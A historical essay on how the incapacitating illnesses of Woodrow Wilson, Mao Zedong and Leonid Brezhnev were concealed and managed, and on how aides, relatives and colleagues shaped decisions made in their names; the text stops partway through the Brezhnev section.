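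A person can know that his arm is paralysed without noticing that his judgment has changed. The evidence for this kind of unawareness in Wilson comes from his conduct. In December 1919 he told a senator that he would soon be on his feet and going to the Capitol. In 1920, according to Washington Monthly, he approved a plan to win him a third presidential nomination. But Menger and colleagues write that the people around Wilson hid the severity of the stroke from him as well as from the public. Dercum noted that he had given the diagnosis to Wilson's wife, Edith, and his daughter Margaret, and did not mention telling Wilson. A patient whose doctors and family keep reassuring him may be too hopeful even if his insight is intact. Anosognosia (unawareness of one's own impairment) could plausibly explain some of Wilson's political choices, but nobody has shown that he had it.

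### How the White House hid the stroke

Dercum wrote that because Wilson seemed to improve at times, Grayson "thought it wise to issue general statements only". On 2 October Grayson announced that the president was "a very sick man" who needed absolute rest, as Doherty (2024) recounts in *The last days of Woodrow Wilson*. The White House then blamed nervous exhaustion, or neurasthenia, then a common diagnosis for people worn out by mental work. Lockhart and Satya-Murti, in *"Neurasthenia" and the concealment of Woodrow Wilson's strokes*, explain that the diagnosis was useful because it accounted for a long rest without suggesting brain damage, and its symptoms were varied enough to cover almost anything. They also report that Dercum publicly denied that Wilson had an organic disease or a brain lesion. In mid-October a New York newspaper printed a letter in which Grayson said Wilson's mind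 was as good as ever, and the Dominion (1919) carried the story in New Zealand.

Park rejects the excuse that doctors in 1919 couldn't have known better. Their textbooks treated neurasthenia and stroke as separate conditions, and doctors were not supposed to diagnose neurasthenia if they found organic brain disease. Grayson also had Dercum's written diagnosis in his files. Menger and colleagues defend Grayson as a friend and doctor who kept his patient's confidence. Confidentiality would justify refusing to answer questions, but not giving the public a false diagnosis.

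The cabinet met without Wilson on 6 October. Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, raised the clause of the Constitution that passes a president's powers to the vice president if the president cannot use them. The clause did not say who decides whether a president is unable to serve, a gap that the 25th Amendment addressed in 1967. Lansing asked Wilson's doctor, Cary Grayson, what was wrong with the president, how long he would be ill and whether his mind was clear. Menger and colleagues quote Grayson's own account, in which he replied that Wilson's mind was "not only clear but very active". He added that Wilson was annoyed about the meeting and wanted to know who had called it. Grayson did not give a diagnosis and refused to sign a statement of disability, and the cabinet let the matter drop. The vice president, Thomas Marshall, made no claim to power. According to Washington Monthly,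 he told a reporter that no politician risks the hatred of a woman, least of all the president's wife.

Edith Wilson decided what reached her husband and passed on his answers. According to President Profiles, a reference site, she took important papers to his room, read them to him and wrote his instructions in the margins. She later insisted that she had never made a decision about public affairs, but withholding a paper can also settle a question. Park lists matters that waited for months, including Italy's claims on the Adriatic coast, a treaty with Turkey and several diplomatic appointments. On 18 December Joseph Tumulty, Wilson's private secretary, sent in a list of unfinished business and got no response to most of it. Tumulty and the heads of departments meanwhile ran much of the government. According to President Profiles, it is doubtful that Wilson knew about the raids on Communists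 that his attorney general carried out on 1 January 1920.

President Profiles also says that in mid-October Edith Wilson vetoed a plan by Grayson and Dercum to disclose her husband's condition in full, and that in January 1920 she stopped him from resigning after Grayson had persuaded him to do so. If the second story is true, Wilson had enough insight, at least briefly, to accept that he should go. In her memoir, as Washington Monthly summarises it, she was the one who suggested resignation, and Dercum replied that it would take away Wilson's greatest incentive to recover. The biographer Phyllis Lee Levin doubts that Dercum would have given such advice. Each account shifts some of the blame from one person involved to another, and Dercum's memoranda mention neither plan.

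Wilson's veto of the Volstead Act, the law to enforce Prohibition, reached Congress on 27 October 1919, less than four weeks after his stroke, and Congress overrode it. Menger and colleagues, who misdate the veto to 1918, before the stroke, write that Tumulty drafted the message at Edith Wilson's urging, with help from the agriculture secretary, and that Wilson had not consented. President Profiles describes the veto as Wilson's own. Wilson was known to oppose the act, so the aides may well have guessed his wishes correctly. They could not wait for him to recover, because a bill the president neither signs nor returns within ten days usually becomes law. But if Menger and colleagues are right, three people used a power that only the president has.

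### The senators' visit of 5 December 1919

Two months after the stroke, a crisis with Mexico gave Wilson's opponents a reason to ask to see him. Kidnappers had seized William Jenkins, an American consular agent in Puebla, and freed him for a ransom. The Mexican government then arrested him for allegedly arranging the kidnapping. Albert Fall, a Republican senator from New Mexico, proposed a resolution asking Wilson to break off relations. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee sent Fall and Gilbert Hitchcock, the Democratic leader, to ask the president what he wanted done. Grayson (1919), in *Fall and Hitchcock Interview with the President on the Peace Treaty*, called the errand a conspiracy to make the White House turn the senators away. Grayson told the senators to come at 2:30 that afternoon and set no time limit.

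Hitchcock and Fall stayed for more than 45 minutes. Wilson received them in bed with every electric light on, accepted their papers and discussed Mexico at length. He hoped Fall would reassure George Moses, a Republican senator who had claimed Wilson was unable to work, though he said Moses might be "disappointed". While they were talking, Grayson came in with news that Mexico had released Jenkins the night before. Fall afterwards told reporters that the president was mentally alert and fully able to judge the Mexican question (Fox, 1919, *President Wilson, Mind Alert, Jokes With Hitchcock and Fall*).

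Fall was Wilson's political enemy and had no motive to flatter him, so his testimony is more credible than Grayson's. Grayson's notes are openly partisan. He accused the Republicans of "whispering slander" and mocked society gossips for claiming Wilson was far sicker than the bulletins had indicated, although he knew they were right. He also wrote that he had told Wilson all about the senators' proposal in advance, so Wilson had some chance to prepare on a single subject.

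Wilson also benefited from a mistake in the rumours about his health. Moses had written to a constituent that Wilson had a brain lesion, which was correct, and that he was paralysed on the right side, when it was the left. After Wilson shook hands with his right hand, Fox reported that this had disproved the rumour. Accounts differ on whether the senators could see his left arm. Fox, who relied on what they told him, wrote that Wilson's sweater left both arms free, but Doherty writes that Wilson hid the left one under a blanket.

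A 45-minute conversation can show that a person is alert, understands what others tell him, remembers a subject and jokes at the right moments. Someone with severe dementia or delirium probably couldn't have done all this, so the senators had good reason to dismiss the worst rumours. But they did not test executive function. Nobody made Wilson choose between two unattractive options or told him that a plan he favoured had failed. Jenkins's release spared Wilson the most urgent decision he might have had to make. A single visit also couldn't show how he was on other days. According to Park, Wilson had refused to see Hitchcock a week earlier, though Grayson saw no medical reason against the meeting.

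Hitchcock came closest to a useful test just before leaving, when he asked about the peace treaty. Wilson replied that the responsibility had passed "to other shoulders" and could rest there for a while. Hitchcock could then have asked what Wilson would do if the treaty could not pass without changes. The answer might have shown whether Wilson could change course.

Twelve days later, Park reports, Wilson wanted to challenge the senators who opposed him to resign and stand for re-election on the treaty. A president cannot make senators do this, but Wilson did not drop the idea. In January 1920, in a letter to the Democrats' Jackson Day dinner, he called for the coming election to be a "solemn referendum" on the treaty. Park and Lansing both saw the plan as a sign of disordered thinking. It may also have come from Wilson's youthful hero worship of the British statesman William Pitt, which Lynn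 describes in *The Hidden Agony of Woodrow Wilson*. In a parliamentary system, a leader who loses a major vote may well take the question to the voters.

### The treaty's two defeats

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had attached 14 reservations, which limited what the United States would accept. The most important concerned Article 10 of the League's covenant, its founding agreement, in which members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against attack. Under Lodge's reservation, the United States would accept no obligation to use military force or economic pressure for this purpose. Wilson thought the reservations removed the essential part of the treaty, and he sent messages from his bedroom telling Democrats to reject them, according to Macmillan's *The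 Fight for the Treaty*.

| Vote | Version | For | Against | Votes short of two-thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November 1919 | With reservations | 39 | 55 | 24 |
| 19 November 1919 | Without reservations | 38 | 53 | 23 |
| 19 March 1920 | With reservations | 49 | 35 | 7 |

The November vote counts come from the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which dates the second vote a day too late. The March count comes from a 1920 New York Times headline, *Senate Defeats Versailles Peace Treaty with a Vote of 49 to 35*.

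A group of senators known as the irreconcilables opposed the treaty in any form. In November they joined most Democrats to defeat Lodge's version, which had reservations attached, and most of Lodge's supporters to defeat Wilson's. According to *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 130* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes, senators voted 63 to 30 to reconsider Lodge's version, but it failed again. The day before, Hitchcock had urged Wilson to come to terms with the "mild reservationists", Republicans who wanted only modest changes. Wilson refused, and Park quotes him as declaring in December that he would make "no concessions and no compromise".

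By March 1920 many Democrats had abandoned Wilson's position. On 18 March the Senate backed the reservation on Article 10 by 54 to 26, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261*. That was slightly more than two-thirds of those voting, though some of the 54 would have voted against the treaty even with the reservation. The next day the treaty with reservations won a majority but fell seven votes short of two-thirds. It would have passed if seven of the Democrats who voted against it had voted for it. Wilson could have made that possible by telling Democrats to vote as they liked, though he would then have had to decide whether to complete ratification on Lodge's terms.

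### Did illness cause the refusal?

The first of the three checks on blaming an illness is timing, and Wilson's refusal to compromise began before his stroke. On 11 August 1919, seven weeks before the stroke, he reacted angrily when Lansing advised him to compromise with the mild reservationists. Park answers that Wilson's illness began long before October. He argues that years of untreated high blood pressure had damaged the small vessels of Wilson's brain and that signs of early dementia appeared by 1918. On 19 August 1919 Wilson spent three hours answering questions from Lodge's committee, and Park counted at least 16 errors, misrepresentations and contradictions. Wilson had been able to compromise earlier that year, when he amended the League's covenant to meet American objections.

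Park's evidence of decline before the stroke is suggestive, but it has other explanations. The treaty was easy to change as a draft, but much harder to change after Germany and the Allies had signed it. Park also has no count of Wilson's errors in a comparable interview from a healthy year. Wilson fell ill at the Paris peace conference in early April 1919, between his compromises over the treaty and his later refusal, with a fever of 103°F, according to Washington Monthly. Historians disagree about whether he had influenza or a gut infection. Herbert Hoover, who was organising relief in Europe, remembered having to push against "an unwilling mind" from then on. Park thinks that the fever made Wilson delirious and sped up his decline, and that a small stroke followed on 28 April. But when Park compared the terms Wilson accepted in Paris on German reparations, the Rhineland and the Saar coal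 mines with his earlier positions, he found few real concessions of principle. Park had previously argued the opposite, and his change of mind makes his account of Paris more credible.

Wilson's temper and memory seem to have been worse after October 1919. In February 1920 he dismissed Lansing for calling cabinet meetings without permission. According to Park, Lansing had told Tumulty and Grayson about the meetings, and had indirectly told Wilson. Grayson had also told the cabinet on 6 October that Wilson knew about that day's meeting and was annoyed. If Grayson was telling the truth, Wilson either waited four months to punish Lansing for something he had known about from the start, or had forgotten that he knew. If Grayson invented the annoyance to frighten the cabinet, he was speaking for a president who may not have known about the meeting.

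The second check is for precedent, and Wilson's presidency of Princeton University offers one. Lynn writes that in 1907 he tried to replace the students' exclusive eating clubs with residential quadrangles. Friends advised him to meet his critics halfway, but he refused, exclaiming, "The Truth is no invalid!" When the trustees withdrew their approval, he took his case to the alumni, much as he took the treaty to the public in September 1919. *Woodrow Wilson and Colonel House*, a 1956 study by the political scientists Alexander and Juliette George, focuses on such quarrels. According to Park's summary, it traces Wilson's refusal to yield to inner conflicts that began in childhood under a strict father. On that theory, Wilson would have fought Lodge even in perfect health.

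The neuropsychiatrist Edwin Weinstein gave the Princeton quarrels a medical explanation. He argued that Wilson had his first stroke in 1896, when his right hand became weak, and that others followed, including one in 1906, when he woke up blind in his left eye. Arthur Link, the editor of Wilson's papers, agreed. Lynn blames the aftermath of the 1906 attack for Wilson's ruthlessness in pursuing the quadrangle plan. If Lynn is right, the quarrel of 1907 does not show how Wilson behaved when healthy.

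Michael Marmor, an eye doctor, disputed these early strokes in the 1980s, and the Georges took up his objections. Marmor argued that the hand trouble was more likely writer's cramp or a nerve problem, and that the blindness came from a bleed inside the eye. Some details in Lynn's account support Marmor. Lynn describes pain in the arm, which is not typical of stroke, a retinal haemorrhage in 1906, and a cycling holiday soon after the first attack on which Wilson averaged 33 miles a day. In Weinstein's favour, Wilson's doctors found dangerously high blood pressure in 1906, and the weakness in his arm kept returning. Menger and colleagues, who accept the early strokes as probable, acknowledge that some historians doubt them because so few documents survive.

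The case for early strokes becomes circular when a writer uses Wilson's stubbornness as evidence of brain damage and then uses the brain damage to explain his stubbornness. Lynn wonders whether childhood strokes made Wilson slow to read, but a reading disorder such as dyslexia would be far more likely. Without better medical records, the early strokes are unproven, and the Princeton quarrels remain some evidence that Wilson could be this rigid when he was well.

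Park tries to reconcile the two sides by arguing that disease exaggerated traits Wilson already had. If he is right, the Princeton quarrels cannot settle the question. Park also estimated Wilson's impairment by adding the percentages that doctors assign to different kinds of disability, and put it well above 50% after the stroke. That total includes at least 15% for disturbed use of language, although Dercum found Wilson's speech unimpaired. Park also did the scoring knowing how the treaty fight had ended.

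A healthy Wilson would probably still have rejected the reservations in November 1919. Hitchcock, Lansing and Tumulty all wanted him to compromise, and Levin thinks that Marshall might have accepted a modified treaty as president, but this suggests only that someone else would have chosen differently. Concessions might also not have satisfied Lodge. According to Washington Monthly, he told a reporter that he meant to kill either Article 10 or the whole treaty.

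The stroke is more likely to have mattered by March 1920, whether or not it had damaged Wilson's judgment. In the summer of 1919 he had met undecided senators individually, though he disliked doing it. Park writes that after the stroke Wilson refused such interviews, while the people around him tried to shield him from bad news. A healthy Wilson could have met the senators himself in the four months after the November defeat, and would have heard from them how few votes he had.

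## Rule through interpreters and relatives: Mao Zedong, 1971–1976

By 1974 even people who knew Mao Zedong well could no longer follow his speech. From then until he died on 9 September 1976, he gave orders through a handful of people who interpreted his mumbling, handwriting and nods. Edith Wilson controlled what reached her husband, but anyone who got into his bedroom could understand him. Historians disagree about how much of what Mao's interpreters passed on came from him.

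### From heart failure to motor neuron disease

Mao's health broke down after September 1971, when Lin Biao, his defence minister and chosen successor, died in a plane crash in Mongolia while apparently fleeing China. The political scientist Teiwes describes Mao's "virtual emotional collapse" in *Still Pursuing the Historical Mao* and suggests that Mao could not understand how so close a subordinate had deserted him.

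By January 1972 Mao also had congestive heart failure. His heart was pumping too weakly, and fluid was building up in his body. Most of what is known about his treatment comes from his doctor, Li Zhisui, who wrote that Mao had so little oxygen in his blood that a less robust man would have died. To keep Mao on antibiotics, Li told him that Kang Sheng, a senior colleague, trusted no other medicine. Mao was delighted, decided he needed no other medicine either, and stopped taking his heart drug after one dose. He recovered enough to receive President Nixon on 21 February. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Medical mystery foe that even Chairman Mao couldnt defeat*, Nixon never told the media about Mao's condition, and the Chinese public did not know about it.

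Li reported that by early 1974 Mao could only tell light from dark, and that the muscles of his arms and legs were wasting, especially on the right. Two neurologists examined him that summer. They first suspected Parkinson's disease or a small stroke, then settled on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. A third neurologist, who had seen two cases in thirty years, agreed. Mao's blindness was due to cataracts, not ALS, and an operation in the summer of 1975 restored some of his sight.

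When motor neuron disease affects the tongue and throat, the patient's speech slurs and then becomes unintelligible, and food gets into the lungs. According to the case report *Herbal medicine and acupuncture relieved progressive bulbar palsy*, about 25% of patients first have trouble speaking and swallowing, and survival is usually two to four years. Mao died a little over two years after his diagnosis.

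Neurologists long taught that ALS spares the mind. Jean-Martin Charcot, who published the first detailed description in 1869, used methods suited to finding damage to movement, according to *Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS)* (Hernandez Fustes and Teive, 2026). *ALS and Frontotemporal Dysfunction*, a 2012 review, explains that the belief lasted because doctors did not look for mental changes they did not expect, and because patients who stopped work over slurred speech were no longer in a job where mental decline would show. Current estimates are that up to half of patients have some change in thinking or behaviour, most often in executive function, and that 10–15% develop dementia. Based on the diagnosis alone, the odds that Mao had some such change are roughly even. They would be higher if he also had small strokes.

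### How far to trust Li Zhisui

Li published *The Private Life of Chairman Mao* in the United States in 1994 and died four months later. According to *Mao's Doctor Knew Too Much* (Jenne, 2026), he said he had burned his diaries in a panic and later reconstructed them from memory. His editor, Anne Thurston, spent two years turning a fragmentary manuscript into a book, and his translator suggested that the publisher had pressed for more sensational material. Mao's secretary Lin Ke, his nurse Wu Xujun and Xu Tao of the medical staff signed a statement that Li had lied or misremembered. They dated his appointment as Mao's doctor to 1957, not 1954. Chinese state media, which had a strong incentive to protect Mao's reputation, carried their rebuttal. The disputed years were long before Mao's last illness.

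Scholars are also divided over Li's memoir. The China specialists Roderick MacFarquhar and Lucian Pye found it convincing, according to The New York Review of Books. Teiwes told Bakken in an interview (*Livläkare Li Zhisuis memoarer*, 1997) that Li was a hostile witness who exaggerated his access and sometimes relied on gossip, but was at his best describing Mao's household. If Teiwes is right, Li is more useful on Mao's medical care than on high politics.

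Even Li's medical chapters need careful reading. He writes that he told Premier Zhou Enlai about Mao's diagnosis while Zhou was still waiting for Mao to approve a bladder operation, but he dates the diagnosis to July 1974 and the operation to 1 June. At least one of these details must be wrong, which is unsurprising because Li rewrote his diaries from memory. He also admits that Mao refused to see any doctor for part of 1974, and that Li himself relied on news from Wu Xujun, the nurse who later signed the rebuttal. American records confirm Mao's slurred speech and weakness but cannot confirm the diagnosis, and the party keeps its files on Mao closed.

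### From Mao's mouth to the Politburo

Mao could no longer regularly attend meetings of the Politburo, the party's top committee, which went on meeting without him. His closest attendant was Zhang Yufeng. *The Death of Mao*, the opening chapter of Li's memoir, describes her as a former stewardess on Mao's private train who became his confidential secretary and kept his trust. On foreign affairs he relied on Wang Hairong, a vice foreign minister who was reputedly his grandniece, and Tang Wensheng, an interpreter born in Brooklyn. From the autumn of 1975 his nephew Mao Yuanxin, then 34, carried messages between him and the Politburo.

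| Step | Who controlled it | What could happen to the meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers going to Mao | Zhang Yufeng | Lost, if a paper waited or she read him only part of it |
| Mao's mumbled speech | Zhang or the interpreters | Added, if they guessed and he nodded |
| Mao's written notes | Whoever received the note | Invented, if the reader supplied a context that the few words lacked |
| Instructions to the Politburo | Mao Yuanxin | Added or lost, in his choice of words and emphasis |
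| Reports from the Politburo | Mao Yuanxin | Slanted, before Mao could form his own view |

In the summer of 1974 Li wrote a report on Mao's illness, with diagrams, but left out the most important part, the prognosis, before anyone else handled it, because no doctor would take responsibility for telling the chairman that he was dying. Li gave the report to an officer of Mao's guard, who passed it to Zhang Yufeng, who gave it to Mao. Mao read it and insisted that he had laryngitis, as in 1965. His mistake is poor evidence of anosognosia, since his doctors had withheld the fact that might have corrected him.

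Access to Mao also gave Zhang Yufeng power over people who outranked her. In May 1976 the doctors wanted to feed Mao through a tube in his nose. The Politburo members supervising his care decided that only Zhang could persuade him and called her to their meeting. According to Li, she refused to come, saying she was too busy looking after the chairman, which left them at an impasse.

### Two meetings with the Americans

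The best direct evidence of how Mao communicated comes from American notes. Kissinger met him on 21 October 1975. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* describes Mao either speaking with great difficulty, while Tang and Wang repeated his words back to him for confirmation before translating, or writing on a pad that his nurse held. Four days later Kissinger told President Gerald Ford that the interpreter had to guess at the words until Mao nodded, according to the Ford Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975). Mao could reject a wrong guess this way, but when tired he may have accepted one that was only nearly right.

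In an assessment that the University of Southern California has published as *Analysis of Secretary Kissinger's Meeting with Chairman Mao, October 21, 1975*, an American official suspected that Mao's interpreters had "smoothed over and elaborated" some of his words. Kissinger wrote more mildly in *Talking Paper for President Ford's Meeting with Chairman Mao Ze-dong* that they would "perhaps slightly extrapolate".

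The interpreters probably polished Mao's sentences, but they are unlikely to have invented his argument. He challenged something Kissinger had told Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping the day before. When Kissinger denied that China came last among American priorities, Mao insisted that it did and counted off the five powers on his fingers, where the Americans could see. He also cited a recent book by a New York Times correspondent. When Kissinger asked who the author was, Tang had to consult the other Chinese and promise to look it up, so she is unlikely to have made up the reference.

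Mao impressed visitors, but their meetings tested his executive function no better than the senators' visit had tested Wilson's. He chose most of the subjects, and nobody asked him to decide anything. He told George Bush, then the senior American diplomat in Beijing, that he skipped routine affairs and read only the international news. The American analyst concluded that Mao was well briefed and directed China's general strategy, but could not do detailed or sustained work. Kissinger told Ford that Mao was "on the verge of becoming a vegetable" and yet went straight to the essential points. Small slips prove little either way. Mao gave his age as 82 when he was 81, but Kissinger also got his own age wrong, saying he was 51 when he was 52.

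The Americans also read their own meanings into Mao's words. Mao asked Kissinger whether he could help cure his "present inability to speak clearly". An American analyst thought this was probably small talk about his health, but wondered whether Mao was asking for help to make his voice count in Chinese politics. Mao had a reputation for never wasting words, so his listeners were tempted to find a message in anything he said. The next day Foreign Minister Qiao Guanhua gave his own interpretation of the meeting, a step the analyst called unprecedented, and played down Mao's suggestion that Washington was colluding with Moscow.

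When Ford met Mao on 2 December, Mao said much less. Many of his replies in the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Mao Zedong and Gerald R. Ford* (1975) are no longer than "Good" or "That would be good", although the meeting lasted almost two hours. He may have been weaker, or he may have had less to say to a president who was working through a list of countries. The discussion of Angola, where China and the United States both opposed a Soviet-backed movement, shows Mao and Deng influencing each other. Deng spoke to Mao in Chinese, then told the Americans that South Africa's involvement had offended black Africa. Mao then remarked that South Africa did not have a very good reputation. But when Kissinger asked China to use its influence with Mozambique, Deng said it was impossible, Mao said they could try, and Deng went along with him.

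Mao also told Ford that Wang and Tang had criticisms of Qiao, their own minister. The interpreters that day were Tang and Zhang Hanzhi, who was Qiao's wife. Because they were on opposite sides of the quarrel, neither could easily have altered Mao's words in front of the other. The Politburo was less protected against altered messages from Mao Yuanxin, because its members had not heard his conversations with Mao and could check his version only against an occasional note in Mao's hand.

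### The turn against Deng Xiaoping

Deng had lost his posts in the Cultural Revolution, the campaign Mao launched in 1966 against supposed enemies inside the party. Mao brought him back in 1973, and in 1975 Deng ran the government while Zhou was dying of cancer. Teiwes writes that Mao gave Deng strong support until that October. Mao would let Deng repair the damage from the Cultural Revolution but not let anyone question the campaign itself, which he considered 70% correct.

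Mao Yuanxin was an ally of the radicals around Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, who with three associates later became known as the Gang of Four. That autumn he told his uncle that Deng seldom mentioned the Cultural Revolution's achievements. Deng had also forwarded letters in which an official at Tsinghua University complained about the people Mao had put in charge there, and Mao took these as an attack on himself. By most accounts, Mao had his nephew put the criticisms to Deng in person, and Deng disputed them. Deng then declined to lead the drafting of a resolution endorsing the Cultural Revolution. After Zhou died on 8 January 1976, Mao passed over Deng and made Hua Guofeng, a little-known vice premier, acting premier. Mao Yuanxin compiled his uncle's remarks against Deng, and the party circulated them with Mao's approval.

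Timing, one of the three checks on blaming an illness, is evidence against motor neuron disease as the cause of Mao's reversal on Deng. In 1974, when Mao was nearly blind and his speech had already failed, he was promoting Deng. By October 1975 he could see better. His reversal coincided with his nephew's arrival as messenger, though the Tsinghua letters also reached him in those months.

There are strong precedents for Mao turning on critics when he was neither paralysed nor mute. In 1959, when Defence Minister Peng Dehuai criticised the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic drive, Mao mistook it for a personal attack and made the policy more radical. Liu Shaoqi, once his designated successor, criticised the same policy in 1962 and was purged in the Cultural Revolution. It is harder to judge what a healthy Mao would have done about Deng. He would probably have turned on him too if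 he had heard that Deng wanted to repudiate the Cultural Revolution, but he could have argued with Deng face to face and would have heard from more people than his nephew.

Mao knew about the campaign in its first weeks and spoke of it without alarm, so it is hard to believe that Mao Yuanxin ran it behind his uncle's back. According to the Ford transcript, Mao told Ford, with Deng in the room, that there were many big-character posters (large handwritten political notices) at Tsinghua and Peking universities and invited him to go and look.

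### The Tiananmen protests

In early April 1976, around the festival when Chinese families tend their ancestors' graves, crowds laid wreaths for Zhou in Tiananmen Square. Some of their poems attacked Jiang Qing and her allies. The authorities removed the wreaths overnight, and on 5 April angry crowds fought police and set vehicles on fire. Security forces cleared the square that evening.

Mao lived close by but saw none of this. At a meeting chaired by Hua on the night of 4 April, the Politburo judged the protests counter-revolutionary, and Mao Yuanxin reported the judgment to his uncle. On 7 April Mao approved removing Deng from all his posts and promoting Hua to premier and first vice chairman of the party. The official account blamed Deng for the protests, although he had not organised them, and the party reversed its verdict in 1978.

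Mao's illness probably did more harm in the crackdown than in the decision to drop Deng. Precedent suggests he would have approved a crackdown anyway. In 1957 he invited criticism of the party in the Hundred Flowers campaign, then punished the critics when they went further than he liked. But in 1976 he could not visit the square or call in witnesses, and his information came from officials whom the protesters were attacking or who feared being on the wrong side. A healthy leader who received only that report might well have approved the same measures. The timing does not show whether illness affected his decision, since he had been declining for years and had a heart attack on 11 May.

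In his last year, Mao may still have decided the main questions himself, or his intermediaries may have decided them in his name. The best evidence that Mao decided them is that the outcomes disappointed the people with the most opportunity to forge his orders. Mao Yuanxin's allies wanted one of their own, Zhang Chunqiao, as premier, but Hua got the post. They also wanted to end Deng's career, but Mao let him keep his party membership, which later made it easier for him to return. If Mao Yuanxin, who was Mao's nephew, had been inventing orders, they would probably have favored his allies more. The intermediaries had more influence over what Mao believed, especially about the protests, than over his decisions.

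### Who knew, and why nobody acted

Li says that in 1974 the doctors explained the illness to Wang Dongxing, who commanded Mao's bodyguard, to Marshal Ye Jianying and to Zhou. Zhou understood at once that it was terminal, but Wang could not believe it had no cure while Mao was still eating and drinking. Yao Wenyuan, another of Jiang Qing's allies, had refused to accept the heart failure in 1972. He showed the doctors a photograph of Mao shaking hands with the North Vietnamese premier as proof of Mao's strength, and accused them of disturbing the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer counts 16 doctors and 24 nurses among those who cared for Mao from 1974. Foreign visitors could also see his condition. Senior officials across the country learned only in June 1976 that he was "seriously ill".

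The party had no procedure for declaring its chairman unfit, and Mao's authority was personal, so his colleagues would have had to accuse him. They had seen what happened to Lin and Deng when he stopped trusting them. The radicals did not want to act because their power depended on him. Even Zhou, who was losing about 100 cubic centimetres of blood a day, would not have his operation without Mao's consent. Zhou's wife finally asked a young laboratory technician whom Mao liked to plead for it, and Mao agreed. The party's leaders were no freer to act without Mao in 1976 than they had been during the famine that followed the Great Leap. Teiwes calls it a terrible indictment of the system that the party changed course during that famine only when Mao took the initiative.

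### The note to Hua Guofeng

Robert Muldoon, the New Zealand prime minister, was one of the last foreigners to meet Mao, on 30 April 1976. By that year Mao could breathe only when lying on his side, according to ChinaFile's *Mao the Man, Mao the God*. After Muldoon left, Hua Guofeng stayed to talk about domestic affairs, and Mao, whose speech was hard to understand, wrote him three notes. One, six Chinese characters long, is usually translated as "With you in charge, I'm at ease."

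The note does not specify what Hua was in charge of. He had been reporting on problems in the provinces, so Mao may have meant only that Hua should deal with those. Hua's supporters treated it as the choice of a successor. Its authenticity is widely debated, and Hua, who produced it, had the most to gain from it. Jiang Qing reportedly claimed at her trial that it went on to tell Hua to consult her. Even without the note, there is evidence that Mao chose Hua. He already held the posts that made him next in line, and Teiwes calls his selection a very personal decision of Mao's that caught everyone by surprise. The note also let Hua claim Mao's confidence.

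In another of the three notes, Mao told Hua to act according to past principles. After Mao died, newspapers controlled by the radicals printed his dying instruction as "act according to the principles laid down". Hua objected that three of the characters were wrong. The two phrases mean almost the same thing, but whoever held the correct version could claim to speak for Mao. In October 1976 Hua had Jiang Qing, her three allies and Mao Yuanxin arrested.

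## Colleagues who kept an ailing leader: Leonid Brezhnev, 1974–1982

Leonid Brezhnev had led the Soviet Union since 1964 as general secretary of its Communist Party. On 9 September 1976 he wrote in his diary, "They say Mao has died." He was nearly 70 and had been ill for much of the previous two years. His colleagues on the Politburo knew he was ill, and they kept him in office until he died in November 1982. Unlike Mao's interpreters and relatives, whose influence depended entirely on Mao's trust, these colleagues ran the army, the security police and the foreign ministry. Several of them had helped to vote out Brezhnev's predecessor, Nikita Khrushchev.

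### Eight years of decline

The best evidence of Brezhnev's condition is the log in which his office secretaries noted his arrivals, calls and visitors from 1965 until his death. Dönninghaus and Savin (2021), in *A Riddle Wrapped in a Mystery*, compared it with memoirs and his own diaries. They found that until the end of 1974 he worked 12 hours or more on most days, although some biographers describe him as fairly healthy but lazy. He had probably had a heart attack in 1952, and he took sedatives to sleep. On 25 August 1968, after a week of working day and night on the invasion of Czechoslovakia, he began slurring his words in a meeting and had to lie down on the table. His doctors diagnosed a hypertensive crisis, a dangerous surge in blood pressure. In 1972 he spent 46 days in hospital.

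Brezhnev collapsed again in November 1974 and never fully recovered. Earlier that year Yevgeny Chazov, the cardiologist who ran the Kremlin's medical service, had noticed that he was losing his quickness and his capacity for analysis. The collapse came on a train to Mongolia, after Brezhnev had met President Gerald Ford near Vladivostok to agree on limits for nuclear weapons. His bodyguard, Vladimir Medvedev, wrote that the blood supply to Brezhnev's brain had failed and that he no longer knew what he was doing. Chazov described exhaustion and depression. The doctors restored him well enough to complete the visit, and he went on to France, where President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing remembered him twice trying to postpone talks because he was tired. He went into hospital on 26 December.

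In February 1975 Brezhnev went to his offices only seven times. After a party congress in early 1976 he spent almost two months in a sanatorium, and on at least 13 days that March and April he made no telephone calls. In March 1977 he noted that he had worked through some coded telegrams with an assistant, had not finished, and had gone to watch television. But his condition varied. Anatoly Chernyaev, an official in the party's international department, found him brisk and clear on 24 May 1977, then wrote a week later that he could only read out words printed in large letters. Medals and new titles often revived him for a while.

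He could also still take an interest in government. In the summer of 1981 he had his secretaries telephone the provinces about rainfall and crops, and one Sunday he called the Kremlin himself for the results. In February of that year he had practised his party congress speech in the empty hall, which suggests that he knew how weak he had become.

Brezhnev's decline is more certain than its medical cause. Bratersky (2012) reports that he had atherosclerosis of the aorta, a hardening of the body's largest artery, and that it caused his trouble with speech. Disease in the arteries that feed the brain would explain the speech better. Sedatives and bad teeth can also slur speech, and Brezhnev's diary mentions evening visits to dentists. The historian Roy Medvedev, in *Политические портреты. Леонид Брежнев, Юрий Андропов*, a volume of political portraits, wrote that Brezhnev was clinically dead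 for a time in early 1976 and had several strokes and heart attacks after that. Dönninghaus and Savin list the clinical death among the myths and stories that spread after his collapse in 1974. Their evidence shows a long absence in 1976, but it began only after the party congress closed on 5 March.

Brezhnev's sedatives probably made his condition worse. Doctors reported that they left him depressed and sluggish, but he kept asking for them. He discussed sleeping pills with Konstantin Chernenko, his closest associate, in December 1978. In January 1982 he recorded that Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB (the security police), had given him "yellow ones", but he didn't write down what they contained.

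### What the witnesses had to gain

Brezhnev's secretaries had little reason to slant their log, but after his illness in 1975 they wrote much less about how he spent his days. For the years when his health mattered most, historians therefore have to fill the gaps with accounts from people who had reputations to protect.

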